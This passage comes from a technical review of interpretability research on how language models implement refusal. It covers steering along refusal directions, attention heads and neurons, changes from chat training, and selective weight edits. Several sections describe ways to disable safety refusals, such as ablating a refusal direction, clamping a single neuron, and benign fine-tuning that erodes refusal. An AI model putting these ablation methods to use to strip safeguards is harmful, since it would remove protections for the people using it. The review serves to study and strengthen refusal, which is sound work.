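Strong steering along the stream's direction often produced repetitive text, which the judge counted as harmful, so the 100% for Falcon-Mamba does not mean that the model complied every time. Weaker steering along the same direction could also produce coherent refusals, but only in a narrow range of strengths. The experiment is therefore evidence that the direction from the component tolerates stronger steering, and does not contradict the many studies that controlled refusal with a direction from the stream.

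The likely reason is that the difference in means in the residual stream also includes differences in subject or style, and a single component's output contains fewer of these. The output of MLP layers gave an equally usable direction, so this isn't specific to attention.

### How a head reads a direction

Once r is in the stream, later components have to turn it into a refusal. An attention head can respond to it in two ways, because a head has two parts. The query-key part determines where the head looks. It multiplies the stream at the current position i by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at each earlier position j by another to get a key. The dot product of the two gives a score:

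scoreᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ)

After a fixed rescaling, the softmax function turns these scores into the attention weights Aⱼ, which sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. It corresponds to the matrix W in the earlier formula for a head's output, Σⱼ Aⱼ W xⱼ.

Now suppose a researcher steers by adding αs to the stream at every position. Through the output-value part, the head's output changes by

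Σⱼ Aⱼ W(αs) = αWs

because the weights add up to one. Apart from the model's own rescaling of the stream, this change is the same whatever the prompt and wherever the head looks. Cheng and colleagues translated the vectors Ws into words by comparing them with the model's vocabulary. One head in Gemma 2 2B turned the steering vector into words such as "forbidden" and "prohibition", even when the steering vector itself corresponded only to unrelated fragments. Another did the opposite and removed harm-related words, so some readers oppose refusal, just as some writers do.

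Adding s at every position has less effect through the query-key part. It changes all the keys by the same vector, which adds roughly the same amount to every score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so mainly the change in the query can redirect the head's attention.

Cheng and colleagues tested the two parts by steering a model while holding some of its internal values at what they would have been without steering. The table shows the resulting loss in steering performance, averaged over three models and over steering towards and away from refusal.

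| What the experimenters held fixed or removed | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.83% | 3–15% |
| Values that heads carry | 64.00% | 47–96% |
| The steering vector's direct contribution to those values | 47.00% | 17–86% |
| The steering vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.17% | 23–76% |

Attention heads and MLP layers read the steering vector, and the heads read it mostly through their output-value (OV) circuits. The direct contribution accounts for nearly three quarters of the loss from freezing the values, which means that much of the effect doesn't require a long chain of intermediate steps.

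We can infer less about ordinary refusals from the small loss in the first row, because when the vector is present at every position, a head picks it up wherever it attends. In a normal run, the information about harm starts out at particular words, and a head has to attend to those words to collect it, as the gate head that Frank found in Qwen3-8B did.

### Different vectors, the same connections

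Cheng and colleagues also traced the connections that carry the effect of steering. A connection runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. They estimated the importance of each connection from gradients, let the most important ones carry their steered values, and reset all the others to their unsteered values. If m is the difference between the logits of the steered and the unsteered model's preferred next tokens, the share of the effect that a circuit C recovers is

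(m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

They averaged this over the positions in an answer where the two models preferred different tokens. Recovering 85% took about 900 of 8,790 connections (10%) in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves.

In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues repeated this with three steering vectors: the difference in means, a vector trained to make the model produce the desired answers, and one trained to raise the probability of those answers relative to undesired ones. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet about 90% of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

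Vectors can differ this much and still affect later components through the same direction. Suppose later components read along a direction u, and two steering vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with u, while their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two vectors is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but both change the reading by the same amount. The cone example had the same arrangement.

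The connections might instead be general routes by which any strong steering vector would affect the output from that point. The random sets don't rule this out. A vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as a change of language, would be a better control, but Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal.

### Why the counts differ

The share of the model that refusal seems to need ranges from a thousandth to almost half. The figures measure different things.

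| Work | What it counts | Amount | Criterion | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Attention and MLP layers that write r | 28–48% | Each further omission costs over 5 points | Remove r from outputs |
| *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* | Heads that write r | 67 heads | 80% of the heads' score | Measure writing only |
| Cheng and colleagues | Connections after the steering point | 8–11% | 85% of the effect on next tokens | Reset all other connections |
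| Herring and colleagues | MLP neurons | 0.1% | Fixed in advance | Set activations to zero |

The choice of unit alone can change how widely refusal appears to be spread. OLMo-3's ten strongest heads sit in only five layers, so a search by layer would count five attention layers and include all the other heads in them. Counts of connections are even harder to compare with counts of components. A hundred components have 4,950 possible connections between them, and a tenth of those can involve all hundred components.

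The criterion matters almost as much. Raising it from 45% to 80% of the score in OLMo-3 increases the number of heads from 10 to 67, because many heads each contribute a little. The lists of writers and readers also cannot match, because Siu and colleagues searched for writers before the point where they measured r, while Cheng and colleagues searched for readers after the point where they steered.

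These counts are all consistent with a mechanism in which a few components write a large part of the signal, many others add to it, and later heads and MLP layers read the total.

### The four tests of consistency

If named components and a direction belong to the same mechanism, ablating the components should lower the projection onto that direction. Ablating the heads shared between knowledge and safety refusals did lower it in all three models tested. The search by Siu and colleagues adds little evidence on this point, because removing r from an output lowers the projection partly by construction.

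Removing r from only the named components' outputs should reduce refusal about as much as removing it everywhere. Siu and colleagues' lists pass this test in all four models.

Removing r from all the other outputs should then change very little. The earlier figures show that this holds in Gemma2-2B and Phi4-Mini but not in Mistral-Small and Qwen3-4B, so the lists for those two models are incomplete. This weakens the claim that a short list of components carries refusal, but not the claim that the components act through r, because the experiments removed only r.

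None of these studies ran the most direct test, restoring r after ablating the components. Steering on harmless prompts comes closest. The upstream components write little of the signal that they write on harmful prompts, yet adding r makes the model refuse. Later components can therefore produce a refusal without whatever else the upstream components write in response to harm. But steering may add more of r than any ordinary prompt produces, so its success doesn't show that restoring the normal amount would be enough.

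## What safety training changes inside the model

Developers first train a base model to predict text (pretraining), then train it further to make a chat model. Comparing the two models helps show where the refusal mechanism comes from, but the neuron and direction studies seem to disagree. The neuron results suggest that the further training repurposes existing components, while a direction study of OLMo-3 suggests that the refusal direction is largely new.

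### Neurons before and after chat training

Herring and colleagues repeated their neuron search on the base version of each of their eight chat models. In the two base-chat pairs they examined in detail, most of the 200 neurons that best separated harmful from harmless prompts were in the last few layers, both before and after chat training.

Changing these neurons had different effects in the base and chat versions. When asked how to pick a lock, the smallest Llama base model repeated the question. It wrote that people can learn to pick locks when the neurons were turned off, and began to describe the best way to open a padlock when they were amplified. The chat version complied with the neurons off and refused more firmly with them amplified. Herring and colleagues conclude that chat training turns neurons that previously only distinguished content into a gate for refusal.

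The refusal rates are less clear. The base models refused only 12% of harmful requests on average, which left little to reduce, but switching off the neurons still lowered the average to 8%. The rate fell in seven of the eight models, including from 35% to 21% in Qwen 2.5 72B. The same experiment cut refusals by about three quarters in the chat models and about a third in the base models, so the effect was smaller in the base models but still present. Both figures are uncertain because the experiment had no control that switched off random neurons.

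The individual neurons also mostly changed. Of the top 200 refusal neurons in the small Llama chat model, only 17 were on the base model's list of strongest harm detectors. In Qwen 2.5 3B, 28 were. Llama's overlap is still well above chance, since two random lists from its roughly 131,000 MLP neurons would share fewer than one on average.

This turnover also occurs in tasks other than refusal. The lists overlapped by only 12–29% for naming capitals and choosing verb forms, which models largely learn in pretraining. The neurons for these tasks were also concentrated in the last layers. Herring and colleagues ranked neurons by the raw difference in activation, which probably favours late neurons whatever the task, because activations tend to grow through the network.

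### A refusal direction with a weak precursor

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses OLMo-3's released checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to trace the refusal direction back into pretraining. It computes the direction in the chat model by comparing prompts, then makes the same comparison in the base model to get a precursor of that direction.

The cosine between the two directions was 0.155. For random directions matched to the spread of the activations, 95% of cosines were below 0.070, so the base model has a weak precursor. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low value.

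The precursor came no closer to the refusal direction late in pretraining. Over 13 checkpoints from the last stage, its cosine with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its cosine with the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, and chat training then rotated them by about 40 degrees, leaving a cosine of 0.757 with the base model's versions. If chat training had produced the refusal direction by rotating the precursor a similar amount, the cosine between the two would have been far higher than 0.155.

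Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found the same contrast in other models. The direction that separates true from false statements was similar before and after chat training, but the refusal direction differed. The chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had limited effect in the chat model.

### Base models that already refuse

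The chat model's direction could make a base model refuse only if the base model had some way of turning that direction into a refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found evidence that three base models did. When the prompt presented the request as a user's message to an assistant, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

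In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat version made the base model refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and ablating the direction nearly eliminated its refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism the base models already have.

Readers of the post questioned whether these were pure base models. The pretraining data may have included ChatGPT's answers, and Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of theirs. Kissane and colleagues had therefore included LLaMA 1, whose web data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but more bluntly than its chat version. Steering it with its own direction often made it say that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. Chat training therefore seems to have done more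 in LLaMA 1 than strengthen an existing mechanism.

The gap between this 48% and the 12% in Herring and colleagues' experiment may come largely from the prompts. A base model continues the text it is given, and a refusal is a plausible continuation of a text in which an assistant receives a harmful request. In a test reported in the discussion of the post, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite AI assistant, although in many of these refusals it also claimed to be unable to comply.

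### How both findings can hold

The results fit together if refusal requires information that the request is harmful, a route from that information to the refusal direction, and later components that turn the direction into words such as "I cannot". Weng and colleagues' probes showed that base models have the information. Some base models also have the later components, since adding the chat model's direction makes them refuse. Chat training would then mainly have to build or strengthen the route.

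A simple calculation shows how this could make the direction look new. Suppose harmful prompts in the base model have 3.0 more than harmless ones along a harmfulness direction h, and nothing extra along a perpendicular direction r. The base model's difference in means then points along h. During chat training, some component learns to read h and write g times as much along r. The new difference in means is 3.0h + 3.0g r, and its cosine with the old one is

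1/√(1 + g²)

If g is 1, the cosine is 0.71. A cosine of 0.155 requires a g of about 6.4. The detector can therefore stay unchanged while the measured direction changes almost completely, but only if the new signal is much larger than the old one at the token where the researcher measures. A smaller g would be enough if chat training also moved the harmfulness signal away from that token, which is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that the two signals are clearest at different tokens.

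The same route could explain why a neuron's effect changes. In the base model, a neuron that writes along h affects only the content of the text. Once a later component converts h into r, switching off that neuron also weakens refusal. This explanation works poorly for neurons in the last layers, because few components come after them. Many of the neurons that Herring and colleagues found are more likely to belong to the new route or to the output stage, which would fit the small overlap between their list and the base model's. Information about harm probably survives chat training better than the late neurons that respond to it.

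Checkpoints from chat training would allow a direct test. At each one, an experimenter could measure:

- how well a probe detects harm
- how far the projection on r moves when only the harmfulness part of the activations is swapped between matched prompts
- how often the model refuses

If training builds a route, the first measure should stay flat while the other two rise together. If it builds a new detector instead, swapping along the base model's harmfulness direction should have little effect on r, even late in training.

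Another test is to put parts of the base model back into the chat model. When Zhou and colleagues did this with Llama-2's attention weights, the chat model stayed almost as safe, so training evidently made most of the necessary changes outside attention.

Further training can also weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models fine-tuned on ordinary data. Fine-tuning on one dataset of instructions and answers weakened refusal in all 21 runs, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Harmfulness could still be decoded from the activations. Damage to the route between an intact harmfulness detector and refusal would produce this pattern, but a probe alone cannot confirm that explanation.

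### Small changes that add up

An earlier experiment showed how training can leave the parts of a model that promote toxic language in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which is not a chat model and does not refuse. They found MLP neurons whose writing vectors promoted toxic words, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one text over another while keeping it close to the original.

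After training, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' reading and writing vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The neurons became less active because the residual stream reaching them had shifted away from their reading vectors. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons easier to activate, toxicity rose back to 0.458.

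Many neurons in earlier layers each contributed a little to the shift. Most were inactive on these prompts, and inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations. Suppose 2,000 of them have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each writing vector by −0.005 along some direction. Each neuron adds only 0.0005 along that direction, but together they add 1.0 to the residual stream.

Comparing the activations here reveals a clear direction that comparing the components one at a time would almost entirely miss. If chat training works in a similar way, it can create a new refusal direction without changing any single component much.

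### Different training, different components

Lee and colleagues suggested that the changes were small and spread out because DPO penalises departures from the original model, and that training without this penalty might make the changes more localised. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) directly compared three methods of training refusal, using three base models: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers.

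They then used activation patching to estimate how much the leading attention heads and MLP layers promoted or suppressed refusal. The table shows where they found the main effects.

| Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head that suppresses refusal | One MLP layer that promotes it | Spread over MLP layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | Similar effects across heads and MLP layers | MLP layers, some of which suppress refusal | Similar effects across heads and MLP layers |
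| Qwen3 8B | MLP layers | MLP layers, one of which strongly suppresses refusal | MLP layers |

The refusal directions also differed by training method. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. Two studies could therefore both be right about their own models even if one finds refusal mostly in attention heads and the other finds it mostly in MLP layers.

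ORPO doesn't penalize departures from the original model, yet it produced the most spread-out pattern in Llama. This counts somewhat against Lee and colleagues' suggestion, although widely spread effects are not the same as small weight changes.

The comparison has several weaknesses. ORPO used a different selection of training examples because it needs pairs of answers. The trained models also refused at different rates. On one set of harmful prompts, the Llama versions gave harmful answers to 34.3%, 6.7% and 1.2%, in the order of the table's columns. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how well each model learned to refuse. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rankings of components were stable for some models but not others, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.93.

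Training runs also vary by chance. In the fine-tuning experiments on ordinary data, changing only the random seed shifted compliance with harmful requests by a median of 5 percentage points and by as many as 26. Repeating each kind of training with several seeds would show which differences in components are reliable.

### Freezing the safety neurons

If training determines which components support refusal, developers may be able to spread refusal over more of them. SafeNeuron, a 2026 training method, tries to spread it over more neurons. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeuronGuard* that the method identifies the neurons most important for safety and freezes them during DPO, so training has to improve refusal by changing the rest of the network.

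Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, compared SafeNeuron with ordinary safety training and with a method of their own. They tested the models on 313 harmful prompts after removing neurons that supported refusal. The table gives the share of prompts that led to harmful answers when the most neurons were removed.

| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | Xie and colleagues' method |
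|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 78% | 58% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 86% | 81% | 18% | 6% |
| Llama 3B | 56% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 8B | 71% | 45% | 17% | 2% |

SafeNeuron evidently spread refusal further in some models than in others. It made a large difference in Qwen 2.5 14B, but in the 3B Llama, ordinary safety training was about as effective. In Qwen 2.5 7B, more than half of the prompts still led to harmful answers.

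One likely reason is that frozen neurons stay active, so if they already supply enough of the refusal signal, the other neurons have little to learn. Xie and colleagues switch off the most important neurons throughout training and randomly drop others, so the model can only learn to refuse using the neurons that remain. This resembles the dropout that Huang and colleagues applied to attention heads. Xie and colleagues' method is also closer to the final test than freezing is, which may give it an advantage in the comparison.

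Gao and colleagues identify another problem with freezing: the list of neurons goes out of date as the weights change. Their method repeats the search during training and switches off the neurons that currently best separate harmful from harmless prompts. It adds new neurons to the list when they begin to serve this function.

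## Which account predicts interventions better

Training can change which heads and neurons support refusal, so a list of components that is accurate for one model may be useless for the next. Within a single model, though, researchers can compare how well each account predicts the result of an intervention. "Predicts better" can mean at least five things:

- size of effect: how far the refusal rate moves
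- side effects: how much the model's other abilities suffer
- selectivity: whether the intervention leaves alone the requests it should not affect
- transfer: whether the effect carries over to new prompts and answer formats
- forecast: whether researchers predicted the result beforehand or searched for an intervention that produced it

Forecasts matter because searching through many candidates can make any account look good. Suppose intervening on any one of 20 candidate heads would cut the refusal rate from 100% to 50%, and a researcher tests each head on a different set of 25 prompts. Sampling error shifts each result by about ten points, so the largest measured drop will typically be almost 70 points. Testing the head with the largest drop on new prompts corrects the figure, but it doesn't show that a researcher could have used the account to pick that head without a search.

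### Similar effects from different interventions

In an early comparison, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the parts of a chat model's weights that matter for safety but not for general usefulness. They found both individual weights (about 3% of the total) and low-rank parts of the weight matrices (about 2.5% of the total rank), which correspond to directions. Removing either set weakened safety but left general ability largely intact. If those regions held all of the model's safety, restricting changes to them should have protected it during fine-tuning, but the restriction did not protect it.

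*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that intervening on one neuron changed refusal about as much as ablating a refusal direction did. Several neurons each had such an effect, and the whole mechanism can't be stored separately in each of them, so the result doesn't show that refusal is stored in the chosen neuron. The final choice of neuron also came from a search. As with clamping, the result shows that shifting activations along the neuron's writing vector can control refusal, but it doesn't show how much the neuron contributes in an ordinary run.

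Size of effect therefore does little to separate the accounts.

### Making refusal more selective

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) combined the component and direction accounts. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests of a given kind, such as requests for help with crime, more often without also refusing harmless requests more often.

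They began by looking for a circuit of MLP neurons. They ran the model on a harmful prompt followed by the opening of a refusal, then on the same prompt followed by the opening of a compliant answer. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the difference in next-token probabilities, and kept the top 15–20%. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model to begin with refusals and another to begin with compliance, changing only the writing vectors of the selected neurons. Finally, they added a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights to the original weights.

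The algebra of neurons suggests why such an edit could be selective. If it adds Δᵢ to the writing vector of neuron i, whose activation is aᵢ, the layer's output gains

a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + aₙΔₙ

Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every prompt, but this sum depends on which neurons are active, so it can differ between a question about burglary and one about home security.

The table gives refusal rates for requests about crime. Conditional steering adds the refusal direction only when a classifier flags the prompt. The last row is a control in which Kasliwal and colleagues edited the lowest-ranked neurons instead of the highest-ranked.

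| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| Steering | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| Conditional steering | 81.8% | 1.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% |
| Weight edit, all MLP neurons | 86.0% | 15.4% | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| Weight edit, circuit only | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |
| Weight edit, lowest-ranked neurons | 65.0% | 1.2% | 79.8% | 2.8% |

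Restricting the edit to the circuit gave much better selectivity than plain steering, but the experimental setup gave the edit an advantage. Kasliwal and colleagues trained a separate edit for each kind of request, while the steering vector was a general refusal direction. They also report choosing the edit's strength under a cap on refusals of harmless requests, whereas they tuned the other methods to reach a similar refusal rate on harmful ones. In Llama, conditional steering did about as well as the edit.

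Comparing the circuit edit with the other two weight edits is a better test of whether the list of neurons matters. In Llama, crime is the most favourable case. Averaged over all five kinds of request, the model refused about 65% of harmful prompts after either the circuit edit or the unrestricted edit, and 5.6% and 8.3% of harmless ones, respectively. After an edit to the lowest-ranked neurons, it refused only 45% of harmful prompts, but also fewer harmless ones, so part of the gap may only reflect a weaker edit. In Gemma, the three edits led to refusal of 69%, 66% and 65% of harmful prompts. Many different sets of neurons can evidently learn to write towards refusal in that model, which fits the finding by Eswar and colleagues that different sets of rows were sufficient.

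The edits also increased refusal of kinds of harm they weren't trained on. On another collection of prompts, the Llama edit trained on crime raised refusal of harmful health requests from 50% to 90%, and of sexual ones from 67.5% to 97.5%. Circuits for two different kinds of request shared, on average, 57% of their combined neurons, compared with about 11% for two random sets that each contain a fifth of the model's neurons. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared subnetwork, but edits that all strengthened a common refusal direction would have the same effect. Measuring the edited models' projections on such a direction would show whether the edits strengthened it.

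The edits had modest side effects. In both models, MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K scores within 2.5, but scores on a test of following precise instructions fell by up to 8.5 points. In Llama, refusal of adversarially worded prompts rose from 32% to between 53% and 92%, depending on the edit. Those prompts were all harmful, so a general increase in caution would have produced the same improvement. Each edit also came from a single training run.

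### Isolating one variable

Refusal experiments rarely test components and directions with the same data and scoring. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that does this for other behaviours, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Neither includes a refusal task.

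One part of MIB tests whether researchers can isolate a single variable inside an activation. Suppose the variable is a city's continent. The experimenter runs a prompt about Paris but replaces only the part of the activation thought to hold the continent, using the same part from a prompt about another city. The answer should change to the other city's continent if the prompt asks for the continent, and stay the same if it asks for the country or the language. The score is the share of swaps with the expected result. Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%.

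Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, later added a method that divides activation space into regions. It describes an activation x by the centre μ of its region and a few local coordinates z:

x ≈ μ + Wz

The columns of W are directions that apply only within that region. The table gives percentage scores at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its last column is for a variable that records the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

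| What the experimenter swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 | 68 |
| SAE features | 72 | 57 | 57 | 65 |
| Coordinates | 80 | 59 | 64 | 73 |
| Learned directions | 83 | 64 | 70 | 91 |
| Learned directions, non-linear training | 89 | 78 | 79 | 94 |
| Region centres and local directions | 82 | 63 | 67 | 71 |

Learned directions did better than SAE features on every variable. They have an advantage because an optimiser adjusts them to raise this score on training examples, whereas it only chooses which coordinates, SAE features or regions to include. The higher scores in the fifth row come from the competition, where one team added a non-linear step to the training. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may construct a variable that the model does not use.

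Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons. However, they use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a hidden vector, and the coordinates in the table belong to the residual stream, which in principle has no privileged basis. The result therefore provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

Another MIB task comes closer to comparing components with directions. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name that appears only once. Four attention heads carry information about both the identity and the position of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues predicted how swapping each kind of information would change the model's preference between the names. When they assigned whole heads to one kind or the other, the mean squared errors were 2.82 for identity and 2.45 for position. When they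 used learned directions within the heads' outputs instead, the errors fell to 2.08 and 2.20, so a whole head can be too large a unit even when it carries the relevant information.

Shafran and colleagues found that different variables need different kinds of unit. In Gemma 2 2B, region centres alone were enough for the facts about cities, but leaving out the local directions lowered the score for the answer position from 80 to 39. They did not test whether refusal depends on which region an activation is in or on its position within that region.

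MIB also tests circuits by measuring how closely a set of connections reproduces the model's behaviour at many circuit sizes. A score of 0 is perfect, and random circuits score around 0.7. On the sentences about names, ranking connections by the measured effect of patching each one separately scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in a small Qwen model. The two best gradient-based rankings scored 0.01 and 0.02 in the Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result: patching is slower, which limited them to fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. The second reason also calls for caution about the null results for single refusal heads.

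### Rankings of steering methods

A method that isolates a variable well may not steer a model well. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for making two Gemma 2 models produce text about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive, but Wu and colleagues also introduced a competitive method that trains a direction using a small amount of supervision.

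In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the result for SAEs. They used supervision to select and label the features, which then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from choosing the wrong features or relying on poor labels. People in effect use a label to predict what a feature will do, but most labels describe only when the feature is active.

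Shafran and colleagues steered by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

They scored the output for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. In most settings, region centres steered better than SAE features or differences in means, but prompting and directions trained with Wu and colleagues' method did better than region centres. Each region and each SAE feature had its own description, so the methods were not all tested on the same concepts, and some may have had easier ones.

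These rankings may not hold for refusal. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the system prompt raised refusals of harmful requests much less than the SAE feature did, but the prompt had fewer side effects.

### Where a steering vector comes from

A direction also depends on the text and token position used to compute it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only this source. They steered three chat models to mention a particular thing, adopt a style or emotion, refuse every question, or give nonsensical answers. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and remained readable.

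Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that displayed it. Both figures use the best layers and strengths found in a search. When Ye and colleagues chose these settings on some questions and tested them on others, the prompt vectors still did better by 20 to 29 percentage points in each model.

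Ye and colleagues think that the useful signal represents what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains. To test this, they computed a direction from activations just before the behaviour began, then removed the projection onto that direction from vectors computed partly or wholly from answers. Success fell in all six comparisons. In Qwen, it fell from 52.7% to 33.4% when the vector came from both prompt and answer.

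They also improved the vectors by subtracting a closely matched baseline. For each prompt, they recomputed the activation with the same final question and beginning of an answer, but without the instructions and examples that called for the behaviour. In Gemma, the average of the original activations steered successfully 28.8% of the time. Subtracting activations from ordinary contrasting prompts raised this to 60.1%, and subtracting the matched baseline raised it to 86.3%. Even a well-placed direction evidently contains much that is unrelated to the target behaviour.

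This supports the common practice of computing refusal directions at the template tokens just before the answer. It also fits the experiments in Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, where directions from a component's output could be applied more strongly than directions from the residual stream. Knowing where and when components write a signal can improve the direction, so the two accounts are useful together. But refusal made up only a quarter of Ye and colleagues' average, and their source prompts told the model to refuse everything. Their vector may represent obedience to that instruction, and the gain for safety refusals could be smaller.

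### When the answer format changes

If a refusal direction carries the decision to refuse, its signal should fall whenever changing the format makes the model stop refusing. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked two models each question in its original multiple-choice form and again without the options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they usually refused the open-ended one.

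In Llama 3.1 8B, the open-ended versions of the questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11–0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions of the same questions had about 0.035–0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Similarity to the direction therefore changed with the model's behaviour. Removing the direction also made the model less likely to open with a refusal on the open-ended questions, but hardly affected which letter it chose on the multiple-choice ones.

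The difference in cosine is only correlational evidence. The two versions had different system prompts and different endings, which can shift activations for reasons unrelated to refusal. A stronger test would add the missing amount of r during a multiple-choice run and check whether the model refuses.

Most of the effect came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. When the options appeared without it, Llama had about a 50% chance of opening with "I", its usual first word in a refusal. Adding the instruction lowered that chance to about 5%. The signal along r should therefore stay high when the options appear without the instruction, which researchers could check.

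Epifantsev and colleagues also removed the ten heads that most raised the answer letters' scores. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of "I" rose from under 1% to about 5%. They take this as direct evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusal. But lowering the letters' scores gives every other token a larger share of the probability, so "I" could become more likely without any change in the refusal mechanism. Removing random heads had little effect, but that control doesn't rule out this explanation, because most random heads don't raise the letters' scores.

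In Qwen3-8B, the cosines for both formats were close to zero, few questions led to refusals, and removing the heads did not restore refusal. The evidence that the direction still predicts refusal in a new format therefore comes from one model.

### Results by type of unit

Directions have the broadest evidence for effect size and transfer, while edits to selected neurons have produced some of the most selective changes. In these experiments, researchers used each account to rank candidates and then measured the effects, but they did not forecast a refusal rate from either. The successful numerical forecasts were of other behaviours. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues predicted side effects in proportion to the cosine, and Ahmad and colleagues predicted responses that changed linearly with the dose applied to a neuron.

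The table compares the four kinds of unit on refusal. "Untested" means that none of the experiments discussed so far measured it.

| Question | Heads | Neurons | SAE features | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Frank: 33 refusals became 32 with one head removed, 8 with ten | Herring and colleagues: refusal fell by 32–85 points | O'Brien and colleagues: refusal of harmful requests rose from 58% to as much as 96% | Arditi and colleagues: refusal fell sharply in all 13 models |
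| Side effects | Huang and colleagues: text broke down with about 200 heads removed. Ability scores untested | Herring and colleagues: MMLU stayed within one point | O'Brien and colleagues: MMLU fell by 10–33 points | Usually small for ablation, but Siu and colleagues: MMLU fell by 22 points in one model |
| Selectivity | Untested | Kasliwal and colleagues: 1–11% of harmless requests refused after circuit edits in two models | O'Brien and colleagues: 41–68% of harmless requests refused | Kasliwal and colleagues: 25% and 68% of harmless requests refused under plain steering in two models |
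| Transfer | Four heads recurred across prompt templates in one model. New answer formats untested | Li, Zhang and colleagues: smaller effects on a second collection, inconsistent ones on images. New answer formats untested | Prakash and colleagues: lists differed between prompts. New answer formats untested | Wang and colleagues: worked across languages. Epifantsev and colleagues: tracked a change of format in one model |
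| Forecast | Rankings only. Frank: a ranking by direct contribution missed an important head | Rankings only. Refusal rates untested | Khan and colleagues: crowding partly predicted which features need less steering, but not the exact strength | Candidates chosen by their measured effect. Refusal rates untested |
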